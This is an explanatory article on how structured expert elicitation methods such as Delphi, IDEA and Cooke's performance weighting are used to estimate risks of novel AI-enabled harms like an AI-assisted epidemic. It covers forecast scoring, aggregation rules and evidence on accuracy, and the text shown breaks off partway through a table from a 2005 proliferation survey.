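# Structured expert elicitation as a substitute for data on novel AI-enabled catastrophic harms

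## What expert elicitation is and why AI risk assessment turns to it

Structured expert elicitation collects numerical judgments from several experts under a fixed procedure that aims to reduce bias and leave a record others can check. Analysts use it when they need a probability but have too few past events to calculate one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. Researchers now apply it to harms that artificial intelligence might make possible, such as an epidemic started with an AI system's help. No such epidemic is on record, so researchers cannot estimate the risk from the rate of past incidents.

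### Harms with a count and harms without one

Incident counts do exist for fraud and common cybercrime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. Of these complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

The figures have large gaps. Whether a complaint mentions AI depends on what the victim noticed, and the FBI points out that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. Its ransomware total of $32 million normally excludes lost business and repair costs. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reported that the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online crime to Americans in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total. Analysts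 therefore need estimates even here, but they have a recorded total to adjust and can check their forecasts against next year's.

No comparable data exist for an AI-enabled epidemic. In October 2026, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) still described the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a future event. A month earlier, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used its Claude models for biological work of possible military relevance. The company did not treat these cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

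Years without an attack set an upper bound on the risk, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) observes, but the bound is very loose. If an event has probability p in any one year, the chance of n years in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Capable chatbots have been on the market for roughly four years, and four years without an attack would still have about a 5% chance of occurring if p were 53%. In a 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI reached a stated level of skill, and at 0.3% otherwise. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1.5% by the same 5% standard would take 198 years without such an event. The calculation also assumes that p stays the same from year to year, which is hard to defend while AI systems improve every few months.

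The contrast with fraud suggests a distinction between amplified and novel harms. An amplified harm, such as phishing, is one that people already cause without AI and that AI makes more frequent, larger or cheaper to carry out. A novel harm has no precedent, such as an outbreak of a pathogen that nobody could have designed before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws a similar line when deciding which capabilities need safeguards. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one creates a meaningful risk of a new route "with no ready precedent".

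Epidemics fall partly on each side of this line. OpenAI rates help for novices in making known biological threats as High, which makes it a matter of amplification, and biological terrorism has happened before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted it in the 1990s, and someone mailed anthrax spores to American offices in 2001, but neither episode started an epidemic. For estimation, the number of comparable events matters more than the label. An analyst studying phishing can start from a measured rate and ask how much AI changes it, whereas the starting rate for an epidemic is already a matter of opinion.

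### What could stand in for the missing incidents

Besides expert judgment, three kinds of evidence could fill the gap: capability tests, uplift trials and reference classes. All three are worth having, but estimating real-world harm from any of them still requires someone's judgment.

A capability test measures what an AI system can do under controlled conditions. Cybench, for instance, is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, which researchers can rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. A model's score does not show how many criminals would use the model, whether they could get round its safeguards, or whether the victim's defences would hold. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk".

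In their pilot study, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help, assuming that a given Cybench puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% without AI. They estimated 30–35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer systems have long since overtaken both), and 40–65% for a model that could solve even the hardest puzzles. Cybench provided only the scale of difficulty, and all the percentages, including the 25% baseline, were human estimates.

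Developers sometimes rely on expert judgment even earlier, when assessing what a model can do. When OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra in August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes that conclusion to expert assessments as well as test results.

Uplift trials measure something closer to the harm because they include people in the experiment. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do, or in a risk, that comes from access to an AI system. It is expressed relative to the baseline risk, the estimated risk without the AI capability under study. In the malware pilot, the baseline was 25%, and the models of the time added 5 to 10 percentage points. Each study defines its own baseline, so uplift figures from two studies are comparable only if their baselines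 are.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early trials in biology. In one exercise, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but there was no comparison group with only internet access, so the exercise could not measure what the chatbots added. The RAND Corporation included this comparison in its study, randomly assigning 45 participants to groups with internet access only or with internet access and a language model. The plans from the language-model groups did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant uplift.

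Those results describe models from 2023 and 2024. By 2025 several companies were adding safeguards because their testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The more lasting difficulty is that such trials measure planning on paper, an early step in a chain that also includes making a live agent, growing and testing it, and dispersing it. Peppin and colleagues found no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at the later steps. Even after a trial in a real laboratory, someone would still have to judge how many people would attempt an attack and whether the task in the trial was what had stopped earlier attempts.

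A reference class is a set of past events that an analyst judges similar enough to supply a starting rate for a new one. The rate therefore depends on the analyst's judgment about which events to include. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-state groups carried out five biological attacks in 50 years, which gives a starting rate of 10% a year. If the analyst counts only attacks with a contagious agent, there might be no cases left, and the data could not pin down a rate. Whichever events the analyst includes, they happened without modern AI, so someone still has to decide how far to adjust the rate.

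The alternatives to expert elicitation therefore already rely on expert judgment, which often goes unstated. Elicitation makes that judgment explicit. In protocols such as Delphi and IDEA, experts answer separately, compare reasons and revise their answers, which also exposes misunderstandings. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues dropped two experts' answers after follow-up conversations confirmed that both had misread the question.

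### Probabilities and how to grade them

Experts give subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given what that person knows. A doctor who gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery is stating one, even though that patient's case happens only once. The number may be wrong, but it makes the belief precise enough to compare with other people's and, if the outcome becomes known, with what happened.

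Many questions about AI call for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if an assumption holds, but not the probability that the assumption holds. For example, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for the probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2% assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and 10% assuming rapid progress.

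Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30 of the 100 days they gave a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone shows little skill, since anyone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can achieve it by forecasting 30% every day, without knowing which days are more likely to be wet.

A scoring rule grades both qualities at once. The most common is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

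Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some studies add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score.)

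The rule also rewards honesty. If a person believes that an event has probability q but states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the stated number, and it is zero when p equals q, so overstating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse.

Organisers of these studies usually recruit domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert knows the subject, as a virologist knows how often attempts to grow a virus fail. A superforecaster is a generalist whose forecasts in tournaments, on questions such as elections, wars and prices, have been unusually accurate over several years. A study that relies on only one group may lack either practical knowledge of the subject or tested forecasting skill.

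### Capability, harm given capability, and overall harm

Public argument about AI risk often runs together three different quantities. One is the probability that an AI system gains a certain capability. Another is the probability of harm given that it has the capability, which is a conditional forecast. The last is the overall probability of harm, which takes in the worlds with the capability and the worlds without it:

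P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm if capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm if no capability)

Invented numbers for two experts and a single year show why the difference matters.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains the capability | 40% | 80% |
| Epidemic, if it does | 1% | 0.6% |
| Epidemic, if it does not | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Epidemic overall | 0.52% | 0.52% |

For Expert A, the sum is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.2% = 0.52%. Expert B has the same total, so a survey that asked only for the overall probability would record agreement. But A thinks the capability is unlikely and dangerous, while B thinks it is likely and less dangerous, so if a test confirmed that the capability exists, A's estimate would rise to 1% and B's to only 0.6%. A newspaper could also accurately quote Expert A as giving 40%, 1% or 0.52%, and each figure would give readers a very different impression.

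Risk analysts often split the middle quantity further. Murray and colleagues quote a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. If Expert A put misuse at 5% and harm given misuse at 16%, the product would be 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.16, or 0.32%, which is the part of the risk that AI adds. The formula leaves out the baseline, which is the remaining 0.2% of A's total. Experts in the malware pilot estimated a still narrower quantity. They had to assume that the attacker had already got into the victim's systems and could use the model freely, so the 30–35% is not a forecast of how often such attacks succeed.

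Splitting a risk in this way shows where evidence could help. A test can settle whether a capability exists, and a trial can narrow the estimate for a laboratory step. Experts must still mostly judge how likely it is that somebody will try and that nothing will stop them. Some experts have evidence about this that no dataset contains, such as years of failed experiments or inside knowledge of plots that collapsed. A good procedure can draw out that evidence and combine it. But twenty experts who have all read the same three papers do not provide twenty independent observations, however closely their answers agree. This raises the question of how far judgment can replace data on an event that has never happened, rather than only summarise what people already believe.

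## How Delphi, IDEA and performance weighting work

The main elicitation procedures differ mostly in how they try to stop experts from agreeing for poor reasons, such as deference to a confident colleague. In Delphi, experts answer anonymous questionnaires in rounds. In IDEA, they give private estimates before and after a discussion. In Cooke's classical model, experts also answer test questions, and the estimates of those who do badly get less weight.

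### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi at RAND in the 1950s. They first used it to ask seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first anonymous answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. Nobody ever learned the right number, so nobody could tell whether the experts' estimates had become more accurate as they converged.

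The Delphi method aims to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*). A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and each answers alone. The coordinator then sends back a summary without names, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers), and the experts answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a version with four questionnaires, in which experts had to defend or reconsider answers that fell outside the middle half.

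In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explained each feature as a remedy for a problem with meetings. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, who are seldom the most knowledgeable. Controlled feedback cuts out talk that serves personal or group interests. Using a statistic such as the median as the group's answer reduces the pressure to conform, because experts can still disagree at the end.

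The coordinator also needs a rule for when to stop. Helmer set the number of rounds in advance, using four questionnaires. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe experts revising until their answers converge. They say a typical three-round study takes three to four months. If the process stops at convergence, an expert can end it by giving in. Extra rounds may not help. In one of Dalkey's trials, which ran for four rounds, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that.

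Dalkey tested Delphi in 1968 on students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, with questions whose answers he could look up, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group median changed on 140 questions, and 64% of those changes were improvements. But the answers converged much more than they improved, so the group's error was larger relative to its spread after the feedback than before. Anyone who read the narrower spread as a measure of uncertainty would have been overconfident. How far a student moved depended much more on how far their answer was from the median than on how far it was from the truth.

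If every expert adopted the first-round median, disagreement would vanish but the median would not change. Dalkey's medians improved partly because the students who kept their answers were, on average, closer to the truth than those who changed them. When the others moved towards the middle, the group average shifted towards the better-informed students' answers. This improves accuracy only if the people who hold firm know more. Someone who half remembers the answer to a question about telephones has a good reason to hold firm, but an expert estimating the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic may do so because they have taken a public position. The coordinator has no known answer to check the estimate against.

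Dalkey hoped to reduce the median's influence by telling participants only where they ranked in the group. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tested this in *The Delphi Method, IV* and found that it worked no better than the usual feedback, whereas adding a relevant fact improved accuracy significantly. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, was harsher and judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. A Delphi study should at least publish its first-round answers beside its last, so that readers can see how much of the agreement arose during the exercise.

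### IDEA

IDEA keeps the private answers and the feedback but does not ask for agreement. It grew out of Australian government requests for better advice on biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out its four stages:

1. Investigate: experts clarify what the questions mean, look for evidence and give private first estimates. They may consult anyone except the other members of the panel.
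2. Discuss: the organisers show everyone's answers under codenames. A facilitator picks out contrasting ones and asks what could make the true value high or low.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, although the evidence they cite suggests that adding experts beyond 6 to 12 brings little benefit. They also advise organisers to choose experts with varied backgrounds and specialisms, because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well.

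In one of the guide's examples, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts put it at 0.50 or less, but one very high answer raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. The guide advises against deleting an outlier unless it is plainly wrong, since the expert who gave it may know something the others do not.

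Dalkey found that face-to-face discussion tended to make estimates worse, while Hemming and colleagues cite later work in which a single discussion stage improved them. Part of the difference may come from whether people have to seek agreement after talking or can answer individually. In one of Dalkey's comparisons, the discussion groups had to aim for a consensus, and the questionnaire groups did better on 13 of 20 questions, a gap that chance could explain. When he let small groups talk and then had each person answer individually, the overall median improved on nine questions and worsened on eight. IDEA's experts also answer privately after the discussion, so nobody has to back down in front of colleagues.

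### The four-part question

For most quantities, experts using IDEA give four numbers in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first because people who have already named a best guess tend to stay close to it. The confidence should be between 50% and 100%, since a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range.

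One expert's 60% range is not comparable with another's 95% range, so the analyst rescales them all to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

New lower bound = B − (B − L) × (S/C)

New upper bound = B + (U − B) × (S/C)

B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the target level. Hemming and colleagues report that experts are less overconfident when they choose their confidence level themselves, although asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler.

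Suppose an expert estimates how many of 1,000 comparable attempts at a difficult laboratory procedure would succeed. The expert's best guess is 10 (1%), and they are 70% confident that the number is between 2 (0.2%) and 40 (4%). To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst multiplies each bound's distance from the best guess by 80/70. The lower bound becomes 1% − 0.8% × 80/70, or about 0.09%, and the upper bound becomes 1% + 3% × 80/70, or about 4.43%.

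An expert might give a best guess of 0.3% and a lower bound of 0.01%, with 60% confidence, when the target is 90%. The multiplier is then 1.5, so the new lower bound is 0.3 − 0.29 × 1.5 = −0.135%, which is impossible for a probability. The guide's remedy is to cut the range off at zero, but the expert gave a lower bound of one in 10,000 and never said that success might be impossible.

The new lower bound is negative whenever L is smaller than B × (1 − C/S), which here is a third of the best guess. This will happen often with rare events, because experts on them often think the true figure could be ten times lower than their best guess, and the formula cannot represent that at these confidence levels.

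The rule fails because it adds and subtracts, while people judge small probabilities more in ratios. Dalkey saw ratio thinking even among his students, whose answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000 and formed a regular curve only on a logarithmic scale. An analyst could instead apply the multiplier to logarithms, though this variant is not part of the published protocol. The second expert's best guess of 0.3% is 30 times the lower bound. Raising 30 to the power 1.5 gives about 164, and dividing 0.3% by 164 gives a new lower bound of about 0.0018%, or one in 55,000, which is tiny but possible. For larger probabilities, the logarithm of the odds is safer because it also keeps the upper bound below 100%.

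Hemming and colleagues use the rescaled ranges mainly to help experts compare answers during the discussion, and they tell experts to correct any range that doesn't match their view. A bound of zero causes few problems in that use. It matters more when the ranges are used in further calculations, as in the later risk-modelling method of Murray and colleagues, who fit a distribution to each expert's range and draw random samples from it.

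The four-part question also does not suit every probability. An expert can be 70% sure that between 2 and 40 of 1,000 attempts would succeed, because the number of successes would fall either inside or outside that range. But whether an epidemic will start next year is a yes-or-no question, so 70% confidence in a range of probabilities would be a probability about a probability. For single events, IDEA therefore drops the fourth part, the confidence rating, and asks only for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability.

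### Wording questions about rare events

Each question has to specify the number of deaths, the period, the place and the part AI must have played. If the question is only "Will AI cause an epidemic?", an expert who counts any plot in which somebody consulted a chatbot will give a much higher estimate than one who counts only plots that would have failed without it. Hemming and colleagues advise having at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the draft questions.

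Conditional questions need particular care because experts may disagree about what to take for granted. Lorenz and Fritz compared language models' estimates with human experts' estimates for a ransomware attack and found a persistent gap. They traced the gap to an ambiguity about what the question assumed, and it closed once they reworded the question.

Any number that experts see before answering can act as an anchor, keeping their answers too close to it even when it is irrelevant. The IDEA guide therefore recommends holding back background data until after the first estimates. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues gave the experts the 25% baseline before they answered, which may be one reason their estimates for the models of the time were so close to it.

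The order of questions can have a similar effect. The pilot presented its hacking puzzles from easiest to hardest, which may have encouraged experts to raise their estimate a little with each puzzle. A second panel answering in reverse order would show how much of the rise came from the sequence. Tiredness can also affect answers, and Hemming and colleagues suggest no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

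For small probabilities, the format of the answer matters as much as the wording. An expert who types 0.01 on a form that asks for percentages may mean 0.01% or may have written 1% as a proportion, a hundredfold difference. The IDEA guide recommends frequencies, such as "how many out of 1,000?", because people misread them less often. The denominator has to be large enough, since an expert who thinks the chance is 1 in 50,000 can only answer "0 out of 1,000". Odds such as "1 in 50,000" avoid that limit, and a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million gives small probabilities as much space as large ones.

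Without such help, experts often answer zero. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes experts who give 0% as the low end of their range for a very small percentage. When advice to think in frequencies fails, analysts usually replace the zero with a tiny number such as 0.00000001 so the calculation can run. This changes almost nothing on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it adds several orders of magnitude that the expert never gave.

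A facilitator can also ask for the same belief in two forms. A steady 1% chance a year amounts to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, over ten years. An expert who says 1% for next year and 2% for the decade must expect the risk to fall sharply or has misjudged one of the figures, and a short conversation will usually show which. The facilitator can also split the event into steps with less extreme probabilities. Chances of 20%, 10% and 5% multiply to 0.1%, and each is easier to think about than one in a thousand. But errors multiply too, so if each of those three figures is double what it should be, the result is eight times too high.

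### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not. In an example from Hanea and Nane, a panel forecasting the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030 first estimates recent figures that the World Health Organization will publish a month later.

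For each question, the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts where the true answers to the seed questions fell and calculates

r = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where M is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should be there. If the two sets of shares match exactly, r is zero. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated percentages were exactly right would, by bad luck alone, get an r at least this large. (Analysts read it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.) A score near 1 is good, and one near 0 means that luck is an unlikely excuse.

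With ten seed questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which requires one true answer in each outer interval and four in each inner one. If an expert has two in each outer interval and three in each inner one, four of the ten true answers fall outside the expert's ranges, when only one should. That expert still scores about 0.10, above the 0.05 that analysts often treat as acceptable. Cooke (2022) accepts in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise that keeps the workload bearable. Hanea and Nane would ask at least 15 in a workshop of a day or more.

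An expert could do well on calibration by giving ranges so wide that they say almost nothing, so the model adds an information score:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Here rₖ is the fraction of the whole scale that interval k covers. The scale normally runs from the lowest to the highest of the experts' values and the true answer, plus a margin of 10% at each end. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores about 0.55. When the answers span four or more orders of magnitude, as they may for a rare event, Hanea and Nane advise measuring the intervals on a logarithmic scale.

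An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the average information score. Suppose Expert A has a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 1, while Expert B has 0.005 and 2.5. The products are 0.5 and 0.0125, so A receives about 98% of the weight. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. This imbalance is deliberate because, as Cooke explains, it stops experts from making up for poor calibration by sounding precise. The analyst can also give zero weight to experts who score below a cutoff, chosen to give the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions.

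Performance weighting assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones, which is hard to defend for unprecedented harms. Good seed questions come from the same field and have the same form as the real questions. There have been no AI-enabled epidemics to draw on, so organisers must use questions from nearby subjects. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite in an oyster species it had not infected before, in which the organisers asked about related parasites and oysters. For AI and biology, the equivalents might be success rates in unpublished laboratory trials or the results of past outbreak investigations. A virologist could answer those questions very well and still have no idea how many people want to start an epidemic. Hanea and Nane concede that researchers do not yet know how well experts' skill carries over to neighbouring subjects.

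Another obstacle is that Cooke's model mostly handles quantities that can take any value on a scale, such as a number of deaths or a percentage. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions. If each event has a probability of about 1%, we would expect only one to happen in a hundred such questions, which is far more questions than any panel will answer.

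### Combining the answers

For rare events, the rule used to combine the experts' estimates can change the result severalfold. If five experts put the yearly probability of an event at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the mean is about 2.3% and the median is 0.3%.

| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | Only the order of the answers matters, however extreme the highest and lowest are |
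| Arithmetic mean | 2.28% | Each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | Errors are ratios, so ten times too high cancels ten times too low |
| Performance-weighted mixture | 0.64% | Results on seed questions carry over to this question |

The median has the most modest justification. As Dalkey pointed out, it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. It would stay at 0.3% even if the highest estimate rose from 10% to 90%, which is a strength if the expert who gave it is confused but a weakness if they have seen something the others have not.

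The highest estimate dominates the arithmetic mean. The expert who said 10% contributes 2 of the 2.28 percentage points, while the one who said 0.01% could have said one in a billion without visibly changing the result. This makes sense if the experts hold rival theories, one of which is true, because even a one-in-five chance that the alarming theory is right creates a real risk, but it makes less sense if the expert who said 10% misread the question.

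To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Dividing one expert's odds by ten lowers the combined odds by the same factor that multiplying them by ten would raise them. A single answer of zero makes the combined probability zero, so the method depends on experts never using zero to mean "very small".

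The performance-weighted figure in the example assumes that, based on the experts' answers to the seed questions, the one who said 1% gets 60% of the weight, the one who said 0.1% gets 40% and the rest get none. In Cooke's full model, the analyst mixes the experts' whole distributions in those proportions.

Most IDEA studies average the experts' ranges, which can give a very different answer from mixing their distributions. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 5 to 25 for some percentage and another gives 40 to 60. Averaging the ends yields 22.5 to 42.5, centred on 32.5, a value that both experts think very unlikely. An equal mixture of their distributions runs from about 6 to nearly 60, with little in the middle, so it preserves their disagreement. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that averaging ranges did poorly against mixing distributions in large comparisons. They keep it for now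 because it is quick and experts understand it, and they ask analysts to publish every expert's final answer next to the combined one.

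## Accuracy in other fields and the limits of checking rare-event forecasts

Nearly all the evidence that structured elicitation works comes from questions whose answers later became known. Experts have estimated quantities that other scientists then measured, and forecasters have predicted elections and wars. The better procedures do fairly well on such questions. Nobody has a comparable record for unprecedented catastrophes, and assembling one is difficult under any protocol because such events happen too rarely to show whether the forecast probabilities were accurate.

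### Panels checked against known answers

Cooke's model is the easiest to test because every panel answers seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate on questions from their own fields. An expert can meet this standard even if four of ten true answers fall outside the stated 90% ranges.

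In an earlier paper, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the same 33 studies. However, the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results, which biases it toward performance weighting. A fairer test would score the results on the target questions, but their answers rarely become available.

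Colson and Cooke therefore split each study's seed questions, using 80% to set the weights and the rest to grade the combined forecast. Performance weighting still did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. It did better because it was more precise. On the held-out questions, its ranges were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but its statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters as high. That trade-off suits planning a fisheries budget better than planning against a catastrophe, where the serious mistake is a range too narrow to include the disaster.

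Experts who score well on ten or so questions might have been lucky. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested this on a larger collection of 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel to create artificial experts with no consistent skill, then compared these with the real experts. Shuffling would produce the differences seen in the real panels less than once in a million tries, so some experts really are better than others. The test covers only skill within a field and doesn't show whether that skill carries over to neighbouring fields.

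There is less evidence for IDEA. In a trial published in 2018, Hemming and colleagues divided 76 participants into eight groups and had them forecast 14 physical and biological measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. When compared with the actual measurements, the pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individual members, and the estimates after discussion were more accurate than the first ones. Some of the improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which should also help with unprecedented events, where experts are at least as likely to misread a question.

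### Tournaments and prediction markets

The case for superforecasters rests on a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015, with 100 to 150 questions a year on world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year designated roughly the most accurate 2% as superforecasters. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by the project's co-leader Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Superforecasters were more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were at 100 days. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, far more than would be expected by chance.

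Nearly all of those questions resolved within a year. In Tetlock's earlier work on political experts, accuracy fell close to chance by about five years out. Studies of AI risk often recruit superforecasters to answer questions about 2030, 2050 or 2100, but nobody has measured how much of their advantage lasts over those horizons.

By far the largest test of calibration, whose preprint is titled *The knowability of the future*, appeared in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms, covering ten years, twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Three of the platforms, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. The fourth, Metaculus, collects forecasts without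 trading.

Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reported that this match was already visible a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Accuracy kept rising after that, mainly because traders got better at separating events that would happen from those that would not. But the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of those involving elections. The abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), describes these as systematic errors "in highly consequential areas".

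The bias in technology and conflict forecasts is not enough reason to lower forecasts of AI-enabled attacks, although such attacks belong to both categories. The bias was found in traders' forecasts of events common enough to be counted, and a correction that suits a 20% forecast of a border clash may be quite wrong for a 0.3% forecast of an epidemic.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that forecasts can be well calibrated but uninformative, and prefers to compare Brier scores. Brier scores have their own weakness when probabilities are very small.

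### Reactors

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of disasters with no historical record long before AI researchers did. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its study opened expert judgment to outside review and, according to Colson and Cooke, revealed large differences between the experts. For the successor study, NUREG-1150 (1990), the commission examined five American plants. It trained panels of specialists to give probability distributions on questions that experiments and computer models could not settle, such as how a containment building would behave during a meltdown. It then averaged their answers with equal weights.

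The engineers had two advantages. They could calculate much of the risk from records, because pumps, valves and backup generators fail often enough to count. They also had many reactors. American plants have run for roughly 3,500 reactor-years since 1990 without a damaged core. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of such a clean record would be 84%. If the rate were ten times higher, the chance would be 17%. The record is therefore modest evidence against a tenfold underestimate, but it would be unsurprising if the true rate were three times the estimate.

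Even this check covers only the kinds of accident that American plants have faced. NUREG-1150 analyzed earthquakes and fires for only two of the five plants, and when analysts leave a cause out of a model, they in effect give it a probability of zero. In 2011 a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, whose owner had judged a wave of that height too unlikely to build for.

### The Lugar survey

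The closest precedent for today's surveys of AI risk is one that US Senator Richard Lugar ran in late 2004 and early 2005. He sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied (Lugar, 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). Eight of the questions were about the probability of an attack.

| Event | Next 5 years: median (mean) | Next 10 years: median (mean) |
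|---|---|---|
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

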